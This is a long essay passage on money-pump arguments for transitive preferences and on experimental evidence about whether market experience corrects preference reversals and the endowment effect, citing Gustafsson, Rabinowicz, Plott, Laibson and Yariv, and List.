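In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that Mr. S. could look ahead. Anybody can lose money to someone who knows more, so the argument is interesting only if Mr. S. knows in advance exactly which offers he will get. If he does, he can reason backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction.

Suppose he has become an associate professor and is $2 down. He will certainly pay the last dollar to become a full professor again. So if he accepts the move to associate when he is an assistant professor and $1 down, he will end up as a full professor who is $3 down. He would rather remain an assistant, so he refuses. Knowing this at the start, he sees that paying the first dollar will make him an assistant professor for good. He prefers that to being a full professor, so he pays $1 and stops there, without having paid for anything he already had.

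In *Money pump with foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) answered with a more persistent exploiter. The department head now makes exactly three offers and repeats any that Mr. S. refuses. For simplicity, Mr. S. pays only for the move from associate to full professor, which costs $1.

When the last offer comes, Mr. S. has no later offers to consider, so he accepts it, whatever it is. Suppose he is an assistant professor with two offers left. If he accepts both, he ends up a full professor less $1. If he refuses the next one and accepts the last, he ends up an associate. He prefers to be a full professor less $1, so he accepts the next offer. Now suppose he is still a full professor with two offers left. If he accepts both, he ends up an associate, and if he accepts only the last, he ends up an assistant. He prefers to be an associate, so he accepts the next offer here too.

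His first choice is therefore between ending up as a full professor with $1 less, if he accepts, and as an associate professor, if he refuses. He accepts, makes all three moves, and has paid $1 to end up in the job he already had, even though he foresaw every step.

To decide whether to refuse the first offer, Mr. S. has to predict what he would do afterwards, and he assumes that he would choose sensibly. That assumption is questionable because, by his own reasoning, refusing is a mistake. If he had just made one mistake, he might well expect to make others, and the calculation would then come out differently.

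### A pump worked in full

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, get round this problem by asking for the money at the start. Mr. S. is a full professor, and he knows that the department head will make him up to three offers:

1. He can pay $1 to remain a full professor, and there will be no more offers.
2. If he refuses, he can become an associate professor for nothing, and there will be no more offers.
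3. If he refuses that too, he can become an assistant professor for nothing, or stay as he is.

We can work backward from the last offer. If he is offered the assistant's job, he will take it, because he prefers it to the full professorship. So if he turns down the associate's job, he will become an assistant. He prefers being an associate to being an assistant, so he would take the associate's job. Refusing to pay the $1 therefore means becoming an associate. He would rather be a full professor who is $1 poorer, so he pays. On the numbers above, he would pay up to $99 to stop the department head from offering him two jobs that he is free to turn down.

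Because every choice this reasoning recommends ends the trading at once, the argument needs much weaker assumptions. Mr. S. has to trust himself only in positions he could reach without having made a mistake.

He cannot reasonably refuse both the $1 deal and the associate's job. If refusing both were reasonable, he would still be thinking clearly when the assistant's job came up, and would take it. He would then have turned down the associate's job for one he likes less.

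Suppose it were reasonable to refuse only the $1 deal. He would then still be rational when offered the associate's job, and we have just seen that he would have to take it. But he would rather be a full professor with $1 less than an associate. So refusing the $1 deal was also a mistake, and we never had to ask how he would behave after a mistake.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a version that costs the victim $1,000,000.02. He can pay that sum to keep what he has. If he refuses, he can have the next thing in the cycle for one cent less, and so on down to a final offer at one cent. By the same backward reasoning, he should pay the full sum at the start. This version requires that the victim be rich and that his cyclic preferences hold however much he would be spending. He must also believe that the exploiter is prepared to make about a hundred million offers, which would take more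 than three years at one a second. The argument doesn't need such a large loss, because $1 is enough to show that he pays for something he could have kept for free.

Gustafsson (2024) restates the three-offer version in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* because he thinks the point has not quite caught on. He uses "wealth pump" in place of "money pump".

Critics have also objected that a sufficiently cunning exploiter can trap anybody. For example, an exploiter could make someone an endless series of offers, each giving her another dollar, on the condition that if she accepts them all she must return everything and pay an extra dollar. Each offer looks worth taking, even to someone with ordinary preferences. But a person who looks ahead cannot be required to accept them all. If she expected to accept every later offer, accepting the first would cost her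 a dollar, so she would turn it down. Gustafsson grants that she will miss some gain whatever she does, because she could always have stopped later. But he denies that she has to pay for something she already had, and he counts only such a payment as a sign of irrationality.

### Sticking to a plan

It seems Mr. S. could decide at the start to refuse every offer, remember his decision, and stay a full professor for free. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson asks how it is supposed to work.

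When the assistant's job comes up, Mr. S. wants it. If he turns it down, he acts against his own preference, which already reflects everything he cares about. If his plan has made him stop wanting the job, he no longer has cyclic preferences. He might make it impossible for himself to accept, perhaps by signing a contract. But the story doesn't include that option, and an exploiter could offer it only at a prohibitive price.

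Mr. S. could also say that he cares about not being a sucker, and would rather be an associate than a full professor who has paid for his own job. Gustafsson answers that by then Mr. S. has already lost the chance to keep the job for free, so that loss is a sunk cost. Suppose the department hired Ms. T. as an associate professor yesterday, and she ranks the jobs exactly as Mr. S. does. He is also an associate, but only because he has already made two swaps. Either can now become a full professor for $1. If she would be right to pay, it is hard to see why he would be wrong to do so.

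People sometimes reasonably care about how they got where they are. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin comes up heads, for Abigail. If only the future counted, the mother should now be just as willing to give Benjamin the treat, or to toss again. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

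So he allows the mother, but not Mr. S., to care about the past. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and it doesn't follow from consistency alone. Gustafsson accepts this, and says he is departing from a purely formal theory of rational choice. A reader who thinks it is sensible to hate being a sucker has a good reason to reject the argument.

Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit resolute people, but argues that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute, because it applies to actions one by one. This doesn't show that Mr. S. is irrational, since it only has to be rationally permissible for him to stick to his plan.

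### Bad luck in company

Most people never meet anybody who knows their preferences, can supply the three things they rank in a circle, and wants to cheat them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that you may reasonably think such a meeting unlikely. On this view, Mr. S. was unlucky to have a department head who exploited him, and his bad luck is no reason to criticise his preferences.

Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational can't depend on luck. A man who believes both that his train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten is confused even on days when he stays at home. Gustafsson doesn't claim that cyclic preferences usually do any harm, or that people would be better off without them.

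Even so, it's not obvious that a sure loss always reveals a fault. Rabinowicz compares the money pump with the Dutch book against people who violate a principle called Reflection. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and Reflection roughly requires your present beliefs to agree with those you expect to hold later. Suppose a football fan thinks his team has a 50% chance of winning tomorrow, but knows that after a few beers tonight he will put it at 80%. While sober, he sells for $5 a ticket that pays $10 if the team wins. Tonight he buys it back for $8. He loses $3 whatever the result, yet his sober estimate wasn't wrong, and raising it to 80% in advance would have been silly.

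Gustafsson answers comparisons of this sort. The fan's sober self and drunk self disagree, so it's no surprise that someone can make money from them, just as one can from two people who disagree. Mr. S., by contrast, wants the same things throughout. He knows what he will do at every stage, yet he still can't reach a result he prefers to the one he gets. I think this is a real difference, although Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) left open whether vulnerability to a pump proves that a person is irrational.

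### Ties and gaps

Transitivity also rules out some patterns that contain no cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker, who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three but no smaller difference, now cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. An exploiter can't rely on her to make a swap that leaves her indifferent, so the pumps above don't work on her.

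A small charge breaks the ties. She prefers one free lump to two lumps for 1 cent, and two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents, because in each pair the two options taste the same and the first is cheaper. But she prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one free lump. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the three-offer pump works on her after all.

The same trick can be used on the parent at the school fair, who prefers the safer raffle ticket but prices it at $7 and the riskier one at $9. If she is willing to trade at those prices, she will buy the riskier ticket for $8.50, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for $7.50, which leaves her with no ticket and $1 less. Experimenters have offered people trades like these.

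The trick assumes that a charge, however small, always settles a tie. Often it doesn't. Someone who can't decide between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may still be unable to decide if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson admits that the assumption is a special case of transitivity, the very thing he wants to prove. He therefore offers another route, which uses lotteries. Let a wheel with three equal coloured areas decide how much sugar the coffee drinker gets:

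| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Lottery 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Lottery 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On red, lottery 1 gives her three lumps and lottery 2 gives her one. She prefers three, and she is indifferent between the two lotteries' outcomes on blue and green, so she should prefer lottery 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer lottery 2 to lottery 3 because of green, and lottery 3 to lottery 1 because of blue. These preferences form a strict cycle without any charge.

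Mongin (2018) points out that she might care about the colours. If she is superstitious and thinks sugar unlucky on red, she won't value three lumps on red as much as three lumps on blue, and comparing the lotteries colour by colour no longer works. This is a fair objection to the general proof, but in practice it seems enough to draw lots in a way she has no feelings about.

Some people can't compare two things, so they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Gustafsson has a money pump for them too. Suppose you own an apple and can't compare apples with oranges, and a charge of a cent or two doesn't change that. An exploiter will first offer to let you keep the apple for 1 cent, then to let you keep it for 2 cents, then to swap it for an orange. Accepting any of these offers ends the exchange. If you refuse them all, you can choose between keeping the apple for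 free and getting an orange for 1 cent.

In that last choice you might go either way. So you should accept the free orange when it comes up, because if you hold out, you might end up with an orange for 1 cent and can't end up with anything you prefer to a free orange. One step earlier, you would be choosing between the apple for 2 cents and a free orange, and again you might go either way. Paying 1 cent at the start is therefore the cautious choice. If you refuse, you might end up paying 2 cents for the apple, and you won't end up with anything you like better than the apple for 1 cent.

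This argument is much weaker than the one against Mr. S. You could plan to keep the apple and refuse every offer, and unlike Mr. S., you would never have to act against your own preferences to carry out the plan. Gustafsson is right that an old plan gives you no reason to stick to it, but you don't need a reason if you are allowed to choose either way. His argument for transitivity as a whole relies on this pump, because that argument assumes that a rational person can compare any two things. His case against cycles, with or without ties, does not rely on it.

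### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden define invulnerability to money pumps precisely and show that a person's behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable. This remains true even if they also require the person to be what they call maximally opportunist. They reach the standard theory only by adding two further conditions.

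Their result supports an old suspicion that money-pump arguments assume their conclusion. If avoiding exploitation doesn't by itself imply consistency, the arguments must also rely on the extra conditions, and someone who doubts that rational preferences have to be transitive may doubt those conditions too.

Gustafsson's list of assumptions for his argument against strict cycles doesn't include transitivity, so the argument is not circular. But he does assume that only the options still open should matter to a choice. This is a strong demand for consistency, since it requires people who face the same options with the same preferences to choose alike whatever their histories. The argument will persuade only those who accept this demand.

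### From a person to a market

Given Gustafsson's assumptions, the argument shows that cyclic preferences are irrational even if the people who have them never lose money. But a market can discipline only people who do lose money, so several objections that fail against the philosophical argument matter a great deal when the question is about markets.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, for example, has described a cautious rule for people with cyclic preferences: avoid, where possible, any option that might lead to a result they wouldn't have chosen from the full list at the start. Under this rule, Mr. S. would refuse to pay the $1. Gustafsson argues that Mr. S. would still be irrational, and constructs a more elaborate pump, with lotteries, that takes money even from him. Ahmed replies that such people, irrational or not, do avoid the ordinary pump. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to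 his question, but it is the main point for a market. The same goes for people who stubbornly stick to a plan, or who change their minds after the first lap.

A money pump also requires someone willing to run it. The economist Nathalie Etchart has suggested that most people are inconsistent themselves and so wouldn't do to others what they wouldn't like to suffer. Gustafsson answers that some exploiters are consistent, and others don't follow the golden rule.

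Etchart also suggests that competition between exploiters would lower the price. If one department head charges Mr. S. $50 a move, another can offer the same moves for $40, and a third for $30. Gustafsson thinks Mr. S. would still lose his money and the exploiters would share the profits. That would happen if the exploiters took turns at the old price, but if they undercut one another, each lap would cost Mr. S. little more than the cost of the paperwork.

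*The opportunity criterion*, a paper on how to judge markets without assuming that people's preferences are coherent, supports the more optimistic view. In its model, rational arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences, compete to trade with irrational consumers. The model implies that money pumps do no harm overall if there is enough competition.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, take the absence of arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a sure profit from other people's trades, as the basic principle of economic rationality. In their view, this principle describes the market directly, and individuals appear to optimise carefully only because they have adapted to the market. Mr. S. would then become consistent because inconsistency lost him money.

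But the pump must be expensive to run. The department head must find out that Mr. S. has cyclic preferences, have all three jobs to give away, and be able to make threats that he believes. In a market for a single good, such as the lamps, the department head couldn't start. If finding Mr. S. and moving him through the cycle costs more than the $300 it yields each time, nobody will do it, and he can keep his preferences for life.

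## The view that markets correct their members

A grocer who orders too many strawberries has to throw some away, and next week she orders fewer. She doesn't need a theory of demand, because each mistake costs her money and she soon gets another try. People in psychology experiments often have little to lose and no second try, so one can accept what psychologists report about first attempts and still expect regular traders to do better. Unlike Sunder's random programs, which learn nothing, the traders in this view have to improve.

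Charles Plott gave the view its best-known form, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He supposes that people begin with limited awareness of their situation and of the consequences of their actions. They become rational by choosing repeatedly, seeing the results and having what he calls "sobering and refocusing experiences" (quoted in Kim and Hoffman, *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*). Braga and Starmer (2005) point out in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* that this protects standard theory, because if a novice's odd answers are errors in reporting her preferences, they are not evidence that the preferences themselves are inconsistent.

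The hypothesis predicts that novices will show the familiar biases and that veterans mostly won't. A veteran should rank two things the same way whether she chooses between them or prices them. Her valuation also shouldn't depend on which market she learned in, because experience is supposed to reveal preferences she already had. These predictions are hard to refute outright, since Plott's defenders can always say that a person who still makes errors needed more practice.

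People may also never get the practice they need to correct some of their tastes. *Preference Discovery*, a theoretical paper on how people learn what they like, concludes that a person can rank things wrongly for a lifetime, especially things she rarely meets or expects to dislike. It would predict, for example, that someone who is sure she hates oysters may never find out that she is wrong.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

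Researchers have tested the hypothesis most thoroughly on preference reversal. In the 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets mostly followed the chance of winning, while the prices people put on bets mostly followed the size of the prize. From this they predicted the bias before they saw it, and built pairs in which one bet had the better chance and the other the bigger prize.

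In one pair of bets that several experiments used, the safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. They are worth nearly the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85.

To get honest prices, experimenters ask a person for the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. Suppose the bet is worth $3 to her. If she says $5 and the offer is $4, she keeps a bet she would rather have sold. If she says $2 and the offer is $2.50, she sells the bet for less than it is worth to her. So her best answer is $3.

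*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early experiments. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects played for real stakes in 1971, 32% of responses were the usual reversal, in which a person chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher, and 5% were the opposite reversal. This asymmetry is the reason to call the pattern a bias, since careless mistakes should go both ways.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, as they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. The players bet their own money, and a full game took one to four hours. Forty-four people finished 53 games. Seven were Las Vegas dealers, and others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher.

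The players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the riskier one higher. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 10% of the time.

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which a player could pay to avoid. These help rule out the idea that people inflate their prices because they are bargaining or enjoy playing. Either motive would have raised the price of the riskier bet and so made the predicted reversal rarer. But when players chose the unfavourable bet with a small chance of a large loss, they later priced the other one higher 76% of the time. This figure excludes about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

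The casino evidence suggests that being used to gambling isn't enough to remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about large stakes, because players could make their chips worth up to $5 each but nobody chose more than 25 cents.

### The economists' turn

In 1979 Plott and his colleague David Grether published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that people hadn't been paid enough to think, or were asking out of habit for more than they would accept. One group received a flat $7, and another played for real money, with one randomly chosen decision counting. Among people who chose the safer bet, 56% reversed in the flat-fee group and 70% in the real-money group. Asking for the exact sum that would leave people indifferent, instead of a selling price, made little difference, and Grether and Plott concluded that the phenomenon was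 real.

Braga shows that their finding about money depends on how one counts. Real stakes also made people choose the safer bet less often, so there were fewer occasions for the usual reversal, and its share of all responses fell slightly, from 29% to 26%. The usual lopsidedness disappears if one groups people by which bet they priced higher. In the group with real stakes, those who had priced the riskier bet higher reversed 32% of the time, and those who had priced the safer bet higher reversed 46% of the time. The lopsidedness was clearer in a 1990 experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, in which the usual reversal made up 45% of all responses and the opposite one 4%.

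The economist Glenn Harrison raised a different objection, which fits the idea that people learn from losses. He calculated that an inconsistent answer in these experiments cost a person about 0.6 cents on average, or 12 cents if that answer was the one that counted. Braga replies that Harrison could measure only part of the cost, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. He also thinks people probably don't notice the cost at all. People can't learn from a loss they don't notice, so the natural next step was to make the loss obvious.

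### Pumping money out of students

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien did this in 1985. Their subjects chose between six pairs of bets and priced them all, knowing that the experimenter could make any trade their answers allowed. If a subject's choices and prices reversed, the experimenter made the kind of trades with him that would cost the parent at the school fair $1. A subject who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the riskier one at $5 lost $2 of his $7 starting stake. All the subjects then repeated the experiment.

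The average number of reversals per person, in either direction, fell from 2.42 to 1.60 among people exposed to the pump, and from 1.89 to 1.68 in a comparison group. Losing money helped, but most of the reversals remained.

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu got a much stronger result in 1990 with an experiment that used only a money pump. They presented one pair of bets at a time, took money from anyone whose answers were inconsistent, and repeated the pair until the answers agreed. Of 83 people, 29 reversed their preferences on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third.

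So people can learn to be consistent within minutes, but it is less clear that they discover their preferences. The pump takes money from a subject whose choice conflicts with his two prices, but it doesn't show which of the three was wrong. He can stop the losses by lowering one price, raising the other or changing his choice, whether or not his new answers reflect what he wants.

Tversky and his co-authors tested where the error usually lies by offering people a choice between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In the reversals where that sum lay between the person's two prices, about two-thirds of the people had overpriced the riskier bet. They said it was worth more than the sum, but took the sum when asked to choose. Only 10% had choices that formed a cycle. On this evidence, most people who reverse don't have cyclic preferences in the strict sense, since their choices alone are consistent.

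The money pump does seem to move prices in the right direction, because Loomes and colleagues report that its main effect in later experiments was to lower prices for the riskier bet. In one of these experiments, Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren got the same effects without taking any money, just by telling people about money pumps with made-up examples. Their subjects also put lower prices on long shots outside the paired bets. Since a warning worked as well as a loss, the subjects may have learned a rule such as "don't overprice long shots". This rule is useful, but a person can follow it without understanding her own preferences any better.

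Loomes and his co-authors add that ordinary consumers rarely encounter a money pump outside confidence tricks, and protect themselves by ignoring strangers who knock at the door. For most markets, the important question is whether people learn from buying and selling when nobody is trying to exploit their inconsistencies.

### Learning from an auction or copying its prices

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction, in which the person with the lowest ask sells at the second-lowest ask. The usual reversals appeared in the first round. By the fifth round, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer went mostly in one direction. When people priced the bets on their own, against random offers, the results were similar in the first round but different in the fifth. This is good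 evidence for Plott's view, because it suggests that the market had an effect that repetition alone did not.

However, people may have been copying the price. Suppose five people ask $2, $3, $5, $6 and $9 for the riskier bet, and between $3 and $3.40 for the safer one. The market price is the second-lowest ask, which is $3 for the riskier bet and $3.10 for the safer one. If everybody's asks then drift towards the last price, all five end up asking about those amounts. The reversals vanish, though nobody has learned anything about either bet. The average ask falls much further for the riskier bet because people's first asks for it are more scattered.

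Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, call this drift "shaping". It occurred in Cox and Grether's auctions, where people's asks rose and fell with earlier market prices. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler found something similar with coffee mugs. When the second-highest of ten bids set the price, buyers raised their bids over time and sellers in the matching auction lowered their asks, so the endowment effect seemed to fade. When the ninth-highest bid set the price, bids fell and asks rose. If the auctions had revealed how much people valued the mugs, the pricing rule shouldn't have mattered.

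Loomes and colleagues later designed an experiment to remove this distortion. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and used the middle bid or ask as the price, so that copying the price would not pull the group's typical valuation up or down. The riskier bet had a 19% chance of £18, and the safer one an 81% chance of £4. The students bought and sold each bet in six rounds, learned the price after each round, and at the end chose between the two bets.

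The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as Plott would expect. In the first round, the typical ask for the riskier bet was £1.65 above the typical bid. By the sixth, the difference was 20p, too small to distinguish from zero. But preference reversal hardly changed:

| Number of students, out of 175 | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: usual reversal | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: opposite reversal | 10 | 19 |
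| Buying: usual reversal | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: opposite reversal | 10 | 12 |

The total number of selling reversals went up slightly, from 59 to 61. If errors had been disappearing, both rows should have fallen.

A defender of market discipline can answer that bidders in an auction lose from only some of their errors. If the price of a bet is £4, a student who values it at £5 but bids £8 still pays £4, as he would have if he had bid £5, so he has no reason to change. He loses only if he buys for more than the bet is worth to him or misses a bargain. On this argument, the correction should be strongest among people whose bids are close to the price. Loomes and his co-authors tested this by looking at the 58 students whose final asks for both bets were within 50p of the price. Of these, 17 made the usual reversal and five the opposite one, so they did no better than the other students.

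In ten of the 33 trading groups, first-round selling prices were higher for the riskier bet although most members chose the safer one. By the sixth round, this was true of only three groups. With buying prices, the number of such groups rose from five to eight. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

Loomes and his co-authors suggest that the two biases respond differently because they have different causes. People may ask too much at first because they treat the auction as haggling, and they soon learn from the results that this doesn't work. They probably overprice long shots because they work out a price by starting from the prize and not coming down far enough. Someone who understands the auction perfectly can still do this, and she won't learn of the mistake from the market price, especially if the other traders make it too.

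### Watching the bets play out

The students in that experiment learned prices but didn't see the bets played between rounds, so perhaps they got the wrong kind of feedback. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people followed past prices, but people did cut their bids sharply after a bad result. A moderate amount of exposure removed the usual reversal. But according to Kim and Hoffman, seeing the bets played after each round made the opposite reversal more common, in which people chose the riskier bet but priced it below the safer one.

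This could easily happen to somebody who only reacts to losses. The riskier bet in the $16 example loses about seven times in ten. A person who lowers her price for it after each loss will at first correct her overpricing and then price it too low. If she stopped at the right moment, she would seem to have discovered her preferences. Braga and colleagues conclude that market experience changes behaviour but doesn't generally make it more consistent.

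Information seems to help more when it comes before the decision. Kim and Hoffman showed one group of students ten plays of each bet before asking them anything. Among students who chose the safer bet, leaving out those who priced the two bets equally, seven of 26 reversed, compared with nine of 16 in a group that saw no plays. The samples are small, but the difference is notable because these students learned without a market, by watching the plays and without losing any money.

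The economist Peter Bohm doubted that we could learn much about real trade from any of these gambles. He asked 26 Swedish students who wanted a used car to choose between an old Volvo and an old Opel and to bid for both. None of them clearly reversed, though four bid the same for both cars. Braga objects that there was little reason to expect a reversal, because the Opel's appeal was a good radio and red plush seats rather than a sum of money that might inflate a bid.

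Bohm's other study, which used claims to payments of 1,000 kronor in three months or 1,200 in fifteen, is harder to dismiss. Finance students and bank employees who answered hypothetical questions showed the usual lopsided pattern. But among 32 students bidding for real claims, 15% of those who chose the earlier payment reversed, as did 18% of those who chose the later one. People who know the goods and have real money at stake may therefore avoid the bias, although this group was also small.

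### A market that protects people from the pump

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved that some people with inconsistent preferences can't encounter a money pump in a competitive market. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, starts from the protection that let the kettle buyer pay the going price after she bid $40,000 by mistake. In his example, a mistaken belief that apples will save your life becomes expensive only if you think one particular farmer's apples will save you and the farmer knows you think so.

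His main example is a woman, here called Nina, who is entitled to three litres of milk today, two tomorrow and one the day after. On any day, she gives that day's milk twice the weight of each later day's. Today she wants to maximise ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the litres she drinks on each day. Tomorrow she will want to maximise ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, but today she wrongly believes that she will still weigh the last two days equally then.

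Today she prefers the plan with the larger value of c₁² × c₂ × c₃, and tomorrow she will prefer the one with the larger value of c₂² × c₃. By today's measure, her entitlement scores 3² × 2 × 1 = 18.

Suppose there is only one trader. He offers her 2.91 litres today and 1.46 on each of the next two days. That also scores 18, so she is just willing to accept, and he keeps 0.17 litres. She drinks her 2.91 litres, and the next day she no longer wants to divide the rest equally. He offers her 1.84 litres that day and 0.92 the day after. By her new standard this is as good as 1.46 and 1.46, so she accepts again, and he keeps another 0.16 litres. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 litres, less on every day than she had to begin with.

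Now suppose that many traders compete for her business. Each can win it by taking a little less than the others, until a litre on one day costs exactly a litre on another. Nina then picks 3, 1.5 and 1.5 litres, which scores 20.25. The next day she changes her mind and swaps her remaining three litres for two now and one later. She is back at 3, 2 and 1, and nobody has taken any milk from her:

| Litres on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
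|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general theorem that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. Consumers can hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, however wrong. But their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the satisfaction they get from each day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days, and their total satisfaction is the sum over the days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) points out that the proof also assumes that people know future prices and that these prices don't change.

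Laibson and Yariv give an example of what can go wrong without separability. A consumer today cares only about how much she will have on the third day. She knows that the more wealth she leaves herself for tomorrow, the more she will spend tomorrow and the less she will save. Her best plan today is therefore to throw some of her wealth away, which makes her poorer even though no trader has cheated her.

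The theorem doesn't cover Mr. S., the professor who ranks three jobs in a circle. He has all his conflicting preferences at once, whereas Nina's are consistent at any one moment and change only from one day to the next. For someone like Mr. S., the argument that competition makes the pump harmless depends on other models, such as the one in *The opportunity criterion*.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that trading is good for the people it covers. Suppose Nina starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 litres of milk. In Laibson's competitive market she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. By her own standards on every day, she is worse off than if she had never traded. Her score falls from 18.75 to 18 by today's standard and from 6 to 4 by tomorrow's, and on the last day she has less milk. This isn't a Dutch book, because she has more milk on the first day.

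Laibson and Yariv show that inconsistent preferences could be common even though we seldom see anyone being pumped, because in a competitive market we wouldn't see it anyway. Economists have often argued that people with such preferences must be rare because pumping is. The theorem also undermines the hope that people will learn to be consistent by being pumped. Chu and Chu's subjects learned quickly because they faced a single trader who set the terms and took the whole difference between their prices, as the monopolist does to Nina. Competition removes the loss that taught them. When Nina swaps her milk back and forth in a competitive market, she may notice that she has abandoned her plan, but she pays nothing for doing so.

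Real markets charge for trading, so she might pay a little each time. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that such costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only for people who, like Nina, are mistaken about how they will behave later. Someone whose tastes change just as much but who expects the change would not be caught, and so would get no lesson from the market.

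## Whether experienced traders avoid the known biases

A professional trader may make the same kind of deal thousands of times with his own money, and his income depends on making it well. If markets correct their members, such traders should make fewer of the errors that students make in laboratories.

The American economist John List paid for his economics degree by dealing in sportscards, the pictures of athletes that collectors buy and swap. In *The Effect of Market Experience on the WTA/WTP Disparity*, List (2000) recalls that as a new dealer he hesitated over swaps that more experienced dealers quickly accepted. Within a few months he was making more than five times as many trades and no longer passed up good ones. This made him wonder whether only beginners showed the endowment effect.

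### The swap test

In December 1999, List set up a table at a card show in Orlando, Florida, and gave a present to anyone who filled in a five-minute survey. Some people received a ticket stub from the 1996 game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive baseball games played. Others received a certificate marking the pitcher Nolan Ryan's 300th win. After the survey, the experimenter took the other item out from under the table and offered to swap.

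As with the Cornell mugs, about half should agree to swap if ownership has no effect. Suppose 54 in every 100 people prefer the ticket, as 27 of 50 did when List asked people at an earlier show. If 100 people each receive a ticket or a certificate at random, 50 of each, then 23 ticket holders would rather have the certificate and 27 certificate holders would rather have the ticket, so 50 people should swap. The total is 50 whatever share of people prefer the ticket.

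List tested 74 dealers and 74 other visitors. Thirty-three of the dealers (about 45%) swapped the gift they were given, compared with 17 of the other visitors (23%). Among those other visitors, 14 of the 30 who made at least six trades in a typical month swapped (46.7%), but only three of the 44 who made fewer did (6.8%). Infrequent traders who were given the ticket were about 13 times as likely to go home with a ticket as those who were given the certificate.

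Collectors who made more trades a month were more willing to swap, but years in the hobby, age and education did not predict who would swap.

The dealers' 45% swap rate is evidence that ownership hardly influenced them, but it doesn't show that each dealer ended up with the item he liked better, because people who decided by tossing a coin would also swap half the time. The sample is also too small to rule out a mild endowment effect among dealers.

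When List published the study in 2003, he added evidence of the same pattern among people who trade collectors' pins and in an auction in which people stated what they would pay or accept. In a separate 2004 study of stated values, experience mostly affected what people asked for things they owned. Experienced traders asked about $17 less than inexperienced ones when selling, but offered only $2 to $4 more when buying.

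The benefit of trading experience even seemed to carry over to other goods. In an earlier experiment by Jack Knetsch, about nine in ten people given either a mug or a chocolate bar kept it rather than swap it for the other. List ran a test with mugs and chocolate bars at a card show, and the visitors who traded cards most often, eleven or more times a month, showed less of this endowment effect. The market-discipline view depends on this kind of result, since it is of little use if people learn to avoid a bias only with the goods they usually trade.

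### Learning or selection

People who don't mind parting with their possessions may be the ones who become dealers. List thanks the economist Colin Camerer for pointing this out. Lifeguards, similarly, swim well partly because bad swimmers don't apply for the job. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, call the market a "catalyst" for rationality if it changes people and a "filter" if it sorts them. A filter can fill a market with sensible traders without correcting anyone's biases.

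To test whether trading makes people more willing to swap, List first went back to some of the same collectors about a year later. Those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. But they had chosen whether to trade more, so their attitude to their possessions may have changed first.

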